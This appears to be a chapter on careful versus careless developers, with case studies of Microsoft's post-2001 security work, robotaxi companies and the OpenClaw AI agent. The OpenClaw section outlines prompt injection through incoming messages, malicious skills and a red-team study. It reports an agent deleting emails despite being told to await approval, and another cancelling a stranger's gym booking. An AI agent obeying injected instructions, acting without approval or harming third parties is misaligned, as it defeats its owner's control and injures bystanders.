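Code Red, the first of the large worms, infected more than 300,000 computers in about two weeks in the summer of 2001, including some at the US Department of Defense. Nimda followed in September. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the two worms led some customers to reconsider using Internet Information Services, the company's web server. The worms had hit a product that customers could replace more easily than the operating system on their desktop computers, because people can visit a website without knowing what software runs it.

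That October, Microsoft paused work on .NET, its new set of tools for programmers, to train the team and search for security bugs. On January 15, 2002, Gates sent every employee a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. When employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." The Register, a news site, was sceptical. Gates had cited a change to Outlook, the company's email program, as a good example, and The Register replied that it had taken years of public humiliation to get that change.

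Microsoft then ordered 8,500 software engineers to stop writing new code and review the existing Windows code. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the halt was supposed to last a month but lasted nearly two. Gates later described ten weeks of training and analysis in a memo that CRN, a trade publication, printed in full (*Gates Memo*). The engineers learned threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want and every way to reach it. This exercise uncovered half of the bugs they identified. The company also decided to turn off several services by default in the next server version of Windows, giving attackers fewer ways in.

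Gates put the cost of improving Windows security in 2002 at more than $200 million. Microsoft's revenue was more than $7.2 billion in one quarter of that year, so the effort cost less than 1% of annual revenue at that rate. It also took 8,500 people ten weeks, or about 1,600 person-years, which is more than most competitors could have spared.

The server version of Windows was delayed for longer than the halt lasted. Microsoft had hoped to release it by the end of 2001 and had already missed that date before the memo. Galli (2002), in *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*, reported in March that the release had slipped from the first half of 2002 to the second, partly because of the security work. The product, renamed Windows Server 2003, came out on April 24, 2003, almost ten months after that first half ended.

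Microsoft says that more than 5,000 developers worked on it for over three years. If the project took 36 months, the ten-week halt added about 7% to the time it would otherwise have taken. If security caused the entire ten-month slip, it added about 38%. The true figure is probably between the two, since Microsoft also gave other reasons for the delay, such as testing and customer feedback. Even the higher figure is below Yudkowsky's 50%, but his estimate was for a new kind of product, while Microsoft was repairing existing software whose features and customers it wanted to keep.

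### Fewer flaws, though not immediately

Microsoft counted the security bulletins (public notices about flaws) it issued for products before and after the security work. The Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important.

| Product | Period compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server | First 320 days on sale, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
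| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after a major update | 7 | 1 |

These are large drops, but the company was judging its own work. Critics objected that it had used a different severity scale when Windows 2000 came out. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replies that staff had re-rated the old bulletins under the newer rules. One bulletin can also cover several flaws. When Microsoft (2005) compared flaws instead of bulletins over the first year, the drop was 63% rather than 78%. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on security at Microsoft, called the results encouraging in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) but said it was too early to be sure.

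The improvement took years to reach most customers. Microsoft issued 100 security bulletins for all its products in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (April 2003) observed that the vast majority of Windows computers still ran versions from before the security work. The columnist expected the newer server versions to take several years to make up even half of the server versions in use.

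The worms continued in January 2003, when SQL Slammer infected tens of thousands of computers within minutes through a flaw that Microsoft had patched months before. Blaster followed in August. It spread among computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, so the engineers had missed it during the halt.

Anderson's paper helps explain why they could not find everything. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, ten times what his own inputs imply, but the attacker has the advantage either way.)

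He also sees ways to improve the defender's chances. If many bugs are of one kind, a single change to the compiler, which turns programmers' code into a working program, might remove them all. Microsoft's compiler team began working on defences like this after the 2001 worms.

Microsoft turned the emergency halt into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams model threats during design, test the software with deliberately malformed data, and submit to a final review by a separate security team. Lipner and Howard write that this review happens two to six months before the software is finished. They also say that the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweigh the costs, though they give no figures for either. Microsoft was therefore more careful after it had won the market than while it was competing for it. Even so, it reports issuing more than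 7,600 identifiers for individual flaws in the 20 years after the memo.

### OpenBSD, the careful system that stayed small

OpenBSD, the free operating system that Coral admired, shows that a careful product can win little of the market. Its developers started the project in 1995 and have searched its code for security flaws ever since. They leave most network services off until the user turns them on, and they remove features they don't think they can maintain safely. For example, they dropped support for Bluetooth in 2014 and later for running Linux programs.

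Nobody has a reliable count of OpenBSD's users, because anyone can copy it without telling the developers. Its share of desktop computers has always been far below 1%, and surveys of operating systems often don't list it separately. Someone who moved from Windows to OpenBSD in 2001 would have been much safer from Code Red, but would still have had to give up Microsoft Office and most other commercial programs.

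The comparison is unfair to careful developers in one way. A small group of volunteers built OpenBSD for people who wanted a secure system and made little attempt to sell it to everyone else. A company with Microsoft's money and the volunteers' concern for security might have done much better, though it would still have had to persuade programmers to write for its system.

OpenBSD's developers did win a very large share of a smaller market. In 1999 they released OpenSSH, a program that lets people control a remote computer over an encrypted connection. It became a standard part of Linux and of Apple's computers, and Microsoft later added it to Windows. People could adopt OpenSSH without giving anything up because it worked with the systems they already had.

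### Does the first company usually win?

Anderson's argument can suggest that whoever enters a market first will keep it, and older studies supported this idea. In *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986), Glen Urban and colleagues studied 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer goods and found that the earlier a brand entered, the larger its share tended to be. Studies based on a large business database called PIMS found that pioneers had an average share of about 30%, and that almost half of them led their markets.

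Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, thought these figures made pioneers look too successful because, as Lieberman says, the data left out pioneers that had failed. The PIMS researchers also let companies classify themselves, and 52% claimed to be one of the pioneers in their market. Urban and colleagues had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Golder and Tellis found one that had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

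They avoided these problems by reading what people had written when each market was new, using 450 articles and 125 books. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and calculated success rates for the 36 categories where they could identify the first company to sell the product. They also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

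| | First company to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, nearly twice the average when failed pioneers are included. Even the lower average is probably too high, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included seven markets with famous pioneers.

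Most of these markets, such as detergent, have little in common with software because the product doesn't become more useful when more people buy it. Telephones, fax machines, video recorders, video games and personal computers are closer, because their value depends on other people using them or making things for them. When Golder and Tellis did their study, Bell, the telephone company, was the only pioneer in those five markets that still led. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but the leader was IBM, which entered the market in 1981.

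IBM's machine ran an operating system from Microsoft, which became an early leader without being a pioneer. Apple sold the Mac, with its windows and mouse, almost two years before Microsoft released the first version of Windows. Anderson is right that speed matters in a market like this, but a company has to be quick when customers and programmers are settling on a standard, which may be long after the first product goes on sale.

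Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War, which gives a careful developer more time than a strict race to be first. But Golder and Tellis identified early leaders by their success, so these averages don't show how often late entrants succeed. The study also measures market share, not profit, and a pioneer that left the market may have made good money first. It is good evidence that a company doesn't have to be first, but it doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones, so it provides no evidence that extra care helps a company win.

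### Why Microsoft could afford to pay later

Microsoft's customers could recover from most of the damage. Restarting an infected server cleared Code Red from its memory, and installing the patch prevented reinfection. Companies lost working hours and some lost data, but nearly all stayed in business and could buy the next version of Windows. Microsoft could also use what it learned from one worm to protect customers against the next. As SQL Slammer showed, this only worked for customers who installed the patches, and patches could not make stolen information secret again.

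Most of the cost also fell on other people. Anderson cites the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's estimate that the support costs Microsoft left to its users, including the time they spent waiting for their PCs to start and shut down, greatly exceeded the company's revenue. That estimate covers far more than security, but worms also left costs to customers, whose own staff cleaned up the computers without Microsoft having to pay for their time.

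Anderson's best evidence that liability affects security comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, so it had a reason to prevent fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

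The patching calculation can include this. Let *h* be the average harm that an early release does to each customer, and *f* the share of it that the company has to pay. Releasing early now pays if

(*m* − *fh*)*N* > *K*

If *m* is $2 and *h* is $10, a company that pays for a tenth of the harm gains $1 per customer by releasing early, and will release early if it has more than five million customers. If it pays for three tenths, it loses $1 per customer by releasing early, so it will finish its tests first however large the market is, and a larger market gives it more reason to wait. The formula also assumes that a patch can end the harm, which would not be true of an irreversible failure.

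Microsoft's behaviour roughly fits this. It made security a priority soon after customers began to reconsider its web server, when Microsoft itself was starting to bear some of the harm from its carelessness. It could then delay a server release by ten months because most of its customers had no alternative. A new company without such customers might not have survived the same delay.

In Han's model, a careful developer that waits for its careless rival to fail gets nothing, even if the rival wins the market and then does fail. This was close to true for OpenBSD. Windows had several public security failures between 2001 and 2003, and its users mostly waited for the patches.

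## Robotaxis: Waymo against Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Microsoft needed no permit to sell Windows, and its customers bore most of the cost of the worms that attacked it. A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs state permits, and after a crash there is little doubt which company's car was involved. Uber and Cruise rushed into this market and have both left it. Waymo took nine years to open a commercial service and now carries passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

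Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and started selling robotaxi rides in Phoenix in 2018 (Jacobs, *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it. Uber started its programme later, and General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in 2025. Passengers can change apps in a minute, so a company that reaches a city late can still win riders if the authorities let it operate.

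### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looked into the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph. At that speed a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in roughly 100 feet. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving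 Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software detected that a collision was imminent, it was too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the employee to act. She had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

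Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all these failings to an inadequate safety culture, and noted that the unit lacked staff with a background in safety management.

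Some of the missing precautions would have taken very little time. After the crash, Uber re-enabled the Volvo's braking system so that it could work while Uber's software was driving. Teaching the software to predict jaywalkers was presumably a much bigger job, but a second employee or a working backup brake could have protected Herzberg in the meantime.

Uber ended its tests in Arizona that May. In 2020 it sold the unit to Aurora, a smaller developer of self-driving vehicles. The sale came more than two years after the crash, when Uber was trying to reduce its losses, so the crash can't be the only reason for it.

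### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise went further than Uber and carried passengers with nobody behind the wheel. At its height, it ran services in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024).

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped, but its software classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. A developer's cars could drive for a very long time without meeting this combination of events, and a short test programme would almost certainly miss it.

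What Cruise told officials did at least as much damage to the company. The next day, its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video for them that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise later learned that internet problems had kept officials from seeing the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. Cruise says the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. The firm did find poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's managers had concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

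California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* quotes the law firm that reported on Cruise as calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, GM. The firm's report describes Cruise's dealings with regulators at length but reveals almost nothing about its dealings with GM, so it can't show whether GM had pushed Cruise to hurry.

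The Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and two other agencies opened inquiries, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise stopped carrying passengers, and most of its senior managers left. Mathews (2024) writes that GM's executives said for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back, so their decision in December 2024 to stop funding them came as a surprise.

GM (2024) said it was leaving because of the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market." It did not mention the collision. GM might have left anyway, because robotaxis were expensive and Cruise was losing money. But Waymo kept expanding during those 14 months while Cruise had no driverless service, so the suspension helped make the market harder for GM.

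### Why a permit matters more than a fine

Cruise was also fined $500,000 for lying about the dragging, according to a headline in 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). GM expected its withdrawal to save more than $1 billion a year, so the fine equalled less than five hours of those savings. Losing permission to sell rides is a more serious penalty than a fine of that size, which a company can treat as an ordinary expense.

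A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how long an interruption has to be before it deters a company. Suppose that skipping some safety work lets a company start selling rides *m* months earlier. With probability *q*, the missing work leads to a serious failure that costs the company *L* months of sales. If every month is worth the same, hurrying pays when

*m* > *qL*, which means *q* < *m*/*L*

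Suppose the safety work takes 12 months and a failure sets the company back 14 months, the time between the Cruise collision and GM's withdrawal. Hurrying is then worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 86%. If a failure instead closes a business that would have run for ten more years, the loss *L* is 120 months, and hurrying stops being worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches 10%. A temporary suspension may therefore do little to deter a company from hurrying unless the company expects its investors to leave, as GM left Cruise.

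Authorities can use permits in this way because robotaxi failures are hard to hide. The cars record what happens around them, and the companies have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Each company also runs its own cars, so it can't blame a customer for using them badly. By contrast, someone whose bank details leak through a flaw in an operating system may never learn which program was responsible.

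When Cruise lost its permits, Waymo was already operating in San Francisco and could take Cruise's passengers. The California permits led to a result close to that in the altered version of Han's race model, where the careful team inherits the prize.

Permits protect the careful company only where officials enforce them. Uber's crash happened in Arizona, and the NTSB found that the state's transportation department had not supervised automated test cars sufficiently. A company that can't satisfy one state's regulators can also start in another state, build up its fleet and come back later.

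### Care, money or an early start

Wessling puts GM's spending on Cruise from 2016 at more than $10 billion, while IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* puts it at nearly $10 billion. Either total averages around $1.2 billion a year. According to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024), GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business takes "quite a bit of capital."

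Cruise's rich parent did not save it, but Waymo could hardly have survived without one. Alphabet paid for nine years of work before Waymo launched its first commercial service, and Alphabet and outside investors have since put billions of dollars into the company. A small firm with the same engineers and caution would probably have run out of money or rushed out a product to satisfy its investors. Any careful companies that closed because they ran out of money would be easy to miss, just as early studies of pioneers missed the ones that had failed.

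Waymo also had a head start, since Google's project was seven years old when GM bought Cruise. It therefore never needed the large resource advantage that a careful company would need if it started late. Its success shows that a careful developer with a rich owner can stay ahead if it starts early. It is much weaker evidence that such a developer could overtake a careless rival that started first.

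Luck may have mattered as well. Uber and Cruise each had one notorious crash, and a careful company could also have a bad crash early. Investigators later found better evidence of carelessness. Uber had disconnected the car's working automatic emergency brake, and Cruise's staff did not tell officials that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo could avoid both mistakes even if it had bad luck on the road.

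### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo publishes research comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, much of it written by its own employees. Boshouwers reports in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Waymo had lower collision rates than human drivers and had driven about 125 million miles with no safety monitor aboard. By September 2026 that total had passed 200 million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

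Robotaxis are difficult to compare fairly with human drivers. They drive mostly in cities, while the national average for people includes quiet country roads. People also fail to report many small collisions. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, gives a rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for American drivers, or about one per 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes, which is two and a half times as high.

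Figures from the California Public Utilities Commission allow a partial check, although Waymo supplies the data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second quarter, when Waymo drove fewer miles. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which assume that collisions happen independently.

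| Fleet and period | Collisions | Miles | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California, April to June 2026 | 291 | 28.2 million | 10.3 (9.2 to 11.6) |
| Waymo, California, July to September 2026 | 201 | 33.3 million | 6.0 (5.2 to 6.9) |
| Tesla, Austin, first eight months | 14 | 0.8 million | 17.5 (9.6 to 29.4) |

The drop in Waymo's rate is too large to be chance. Waymo drove more empty miles in the summer, but its collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%. We can't tell from these numbers whether Waymo is safer than human drivers, because the commission counts even minor contact, which few human drivers report.

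The Tesla figures come from Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026). For most of those miles, the cars carried a safety monitor who could stop them, which should have reduced crashes. But Tesla drove on different roads and reported to a federal agency under different rules, and 14 crashes is a small sample. Tesla's range overlaps with Waymo's for the spring, so the table suggests that Waymo was safer but doesn't prove it.

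Deaths are too rare for any of these fleets to have settled the most important question, whether robotaxis are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate a fleet would be involved in only two or three deaths even after 200 million miles.

### Waymo's recalls and its freeway ban

Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1, 2026, bringing it to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it gave about 1.5 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Nearly half of the miles it drove there over the summer had no passenger aboard, a cost that would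 worry a company with less money.

Waymo's faster growth has brought more problems. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. The company restricted its cars that day and recalled 3,791 of them, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Because Waymo owns the fleet, it could update the software at once without writing to customers, so a robotaxi recall is much less disruptive than a recall of ordinary cars.

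In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts 13 incidents, in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May, and did not return to freeways until the end of July. Hubbard's figures show that Californian rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August. If the pause caused the whole drop, Waymo lost about one ride in eight, though summer demand may explain part of it. By September rides had risen to a record 357,000 a week.

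The repair may not have been good enough. In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered sections closed for roadworks, according to *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an article on the Albanian news site Albeu. The DMV had also stopped Cruise, Waymo's less careful rival, but it still lets Waymo use other roads.

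Waymo's record with school buses is more troubling. Its cars passed stopped buses with flashing red lights, and Waymo said that it had finished fixing the problem in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations happened after the repair. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has improved the software and has received no citations since March 2026.

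Federal agencies are also investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. The child had run out from behind a parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 before the impact, which would have removed about seven eighths of its kinetic energy.

Waymo still counts as a careful developer because it has stopped services for safety and accepted the lost sales. The problem with school buses is the clearest sign that it may be expanding faster than it can check its fixes. Waymo could have kept its cars out of school zones until it had tested the new software, and it would have lost some morning and afternoon rides. Austin's school district asked it to do much the same thing.

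### Whether Tesla is overtaking

Tesla's approach is cheaper. Its cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla sells its two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, to a few private buyers at $29,990, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Tesla can also use its own factories to build a large fleet quickly.

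Tesla's robotaxi service arrived much later than its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised. He predicted a million robotaxis by mid-2020, but the service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars and safety monitors aboard. A crash the following month put someone in hospital, and Tesla did not report this to NHTSA until December, according to Jalopnik. Tesla also withheld details of its crashes from the public until May 2026, when the released reports showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

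In January 2026 Tesla began running some cars without safety monitors. It reports that these cars drove 3.1 million miles by October 18 without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that the injury count leaves out collisions in which another vehicle made the first contact. In one excluded case, a third vehicle was knocked into a stationary robotaxi, and its occupant went to hospital.

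Tesla also estimates how many collisions human drivers would have had over the same distance. If they would have had *x* on average, and collisions happen independently, the chance of their having none is *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. The smaller that chance, the stronger the evidence that a count of zero reflects safer driving than a human's.

| Kind of collision | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance that average human drivers would have none |
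|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag set off | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |

If Tesla's estimates are fair, its cars seem to injure fewer people than human drivers would. Their record of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists means very little so far, because average human drivers would probably have hit none over the same distance either. The cars would have to drive about 18 million miles without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist before human drivers would have, by the same calculation, less than a 5% chance of matching them.

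The outside evidence is less favourable to Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article by a critic of Tesla, finds in the federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage. NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that the cars speed in school zones. The agency lists four reports and no crashes, and has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

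Tesla has passed Waymo in the number of vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas. On November 17, 2026, the state listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles, up from 42 in May, and 1,321 Waymo vehicles. But Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be in service, and that the register doesn't include the number of rides.

Tesla's public mileage counter rose by about 530,000 miles in the week after October 18, while Waymo had averaged about 2.5 million miles a week over the summer in California alone. But Tesla is growing much faster. Its total was 380,000 miles in late July and about a million in early September, so the gap could close within a year if its cars have no serious problems.

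Tesla reached that total in Texas and Florida. The law still requires a safety driver in Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Tecnoandroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), so Tesla has not yet run a driverless service under the California authorities that stopped Cruise.

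## OpenClaw: an AI agent that spread before it was secure

Nobody needs a permit to release an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, put one online for anyone to use and modify for free. It had several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It closely resembles the careless firm's bill-paying assistant. It did its ordinary work well enough to start a craze, but strangers could find tens of thousands of copies over the internet.

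### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It passes each request to a language model, often one from Anthropic or OpenAI, and carries out the steps the model chooses. According to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, it can work with the user's files, run commands, manage email, open calendars and browse the web. Users can also add "skills", which Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* describes as folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Many skills come from ClawHub, the project's public collection.

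OpenClaw's blog gives an example of what people like about the agent. Your brother messages you to ask which iPad you bought for your dad, and you tell the agent to find the answer and reply. To do this, it has to read a message from somebody else, search your private email and reply in your name.

Security researchers worry about this combination. A language model can follow an instruction hidden in an incoming message as if it came from its owner. If the agent also has access to private data and a way to send it out, it can then do real damage. Removing any one of the three abilities would make the agent much safer, but it could no longer answer your brother. Shea-Blymyer, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more interesting and more dangerous. He thought OpenClaw's developers could fix individual flaws but could not easily remove the danger of a program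 that acts on its own.

### How quickly it spread

On January 29, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that the project had collected more than 85,000 stars in about a week on GitHub, the website that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark, so it measures interest better than use. By March 2, the project had 247,000 stars.

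The security company Bitsight looked for copies of OpenClaw that anyone could find from the internet. According to TechTarget, it observed 679 on January 27 and 31,674 on February 8, so the number doubled roughly every two days. Other counts are higher. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, written a year after the launch, gives 42,000, and Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* says the number had reached hundreds of thousands by March. The counts probably used different methods. They also leave out copies that their owners had hidden properly, and a stranger who can find a copy can't necessarily control it.

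Steinberger did not claim that OpenClaw was safe for everyone. In February he wrote that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" (quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026). Another maintainer warned that it was far too dangerous for people who didn't understand how to run a command line. The project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, told Infosecurity Magazine that no set-up was perfectly secure and that he would not give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his own business.

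These warnings were honest, but they left each user to do the security work, and many users were not experts. In China, people called installing OpenClaw "raising lobsters", after the project's mascot. Capelouto (2026) writes in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that grandmothers were doing it too. Thousands of people attended a training session that a health research centre ran in Shenzhen.

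### What went wrong

The add-ons, called skills, were an early problem. Xataka reports that the security firm Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. A user who picked five at random would have had a 47% chance of installing at least one malicious skill, though people presumably prefer skills that others have recommended. Xataka also mentions a flaw that let an attacker take over a personal installation with one click.

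Some failures happened without an attacker. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, told her agent to wait for her approval before acting, but it deleted hundreds of emails from her inbox anyway. According to TechTarget, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Yue studies how to make AI systems follow instructions, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the failure.

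OpenClaw could also harm people who didn't use it. In August, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a message from an agent that was trying to get its owner a place through an Australian gym's booking website. The agent had found that it could cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth to third (Willison, 2026). The gym's website had a serious flaw, but the person who lost the place had never installed OpenClaw. As with the Windows worms, the developer did not have to pay for the harm.

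Companies and governments reacted within weeks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, then wrote in March that such agents were changing what organisations had to protect and making it harder to tell a trusted co-worker from an insider threat. The same month, the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments tried to build an industry around it.

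### Repairs that other companies helped to pay for

Releasing insecure software does not seem to have hurt Steinberger's career. OpenAI hired him on February 15, less than three months after he first published it. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a foundation would take over the project and OpenAI would continue to support it. The foundation is now a non-profit with full-time staff. According to its announcement on OpenClaw's blog, OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, while leading a team inside OpenAI.

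The project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, or about 12 a day. According to Steinberger on OpenClaw's blog, the maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They published only 14 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Many people had evidently exaggerated, but the published reports still averaged almost five a day.

The number of invalid reports also depends on what the project counts as a flaw. Its rules assume that one trusted person uses each agent. If the owner shares the agent with someone untrustworthy, that person gets the same access, which Steinberger says is by design. This assumption helps maintainers deal with a dozen reports a day, but it also excludes some of the risks users face from their figures.

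Steinberger makes a similar complaint about *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. The researchers had disabled safety features and had not used a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. He says they wrote as if this were the normal set-up. His complaint is stronger about the disabled features than about the sandbox, because OpenClaw still leaves its sandbox off by default.

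Repairing OpenClaw while people were using it created new problems. Steinberger says ordinary users lost some features because the team tightened the rules to protect companies that share an agent among many people. OpenClaw's partner VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, also began checking skills. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills an automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

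Much of the help came from large companies. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers to work on security, NVIDIA contributed engineers, and OpenAI gave the project a tool for finding flaws. A careful startup would have had to pay for this work before it had any users. OpenClaw got the help because it had become popular and these companies wanted to build on it.

Version 2.0 came out on August 30, after nearly seven weeks without a release. The project had previously made 106 releases in 230 days. The team delayed mainly to make installation and upgrades work properly, which users would notice. The Register complained that the new version was easier to install but not secure by default, and that it stored passwords unencrypted. The update included work by 569 first-time contributors. Some had no background in programming and used AI agents to write their changes. The maintainers told GitHub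 that this saved time but made changes harder to approve.

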